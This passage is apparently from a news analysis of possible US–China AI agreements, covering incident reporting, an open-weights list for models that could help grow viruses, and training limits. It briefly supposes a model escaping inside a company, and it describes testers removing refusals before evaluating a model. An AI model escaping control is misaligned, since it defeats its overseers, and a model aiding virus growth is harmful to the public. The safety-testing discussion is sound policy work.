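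Incident reporting is the easiest measure to agree on because it doesn't limit what either country can build. Each government would sometimes be tempted to stay silent, since a report might reveal a weakness in its defences or embarrass a leading company. Silence is risky if the other side has seen an attack and wonders who ordered it. Silence is much safer if a model escaped inside a company and did no damage abroad, though that incident might provide the most useful warning. Triolo also thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange.

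A list for open weights would address a danger the United States and China share, because neither wants terrorists to get a model that helps them make a virus. To apply the list, testers would first have to remove a model's refusals, as a malicious user could. If the model then helped beginners grow a listed virus, the developer could still sell access through an API but could not publish the weights. Each country could download the other's published models and repeat the test.

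By then it would be too late to withdraw a dangerous model, so the agreement would depend on tests before publication. Bessent expected an exchange of test methods, which would therefore be a sensible start. China would probably want something in return, since its companies would bear most of the burden. The list would also not cover models that developers use internally.

A common limit on training could also reduce that danger, but it would require far more trust between the two sides. American officials would worry about hidden Chinese data centres, and Chinese officials would worry that inspectors might be spies. The two governments would also have to settle their dispute over chips, because export controls affect how quickly China could reach the limit. Chan considers "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" very unlikely for the foreseeable future. McGuire thinks the modest results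 of the September summit may already be close to the most that the present relationship allows.
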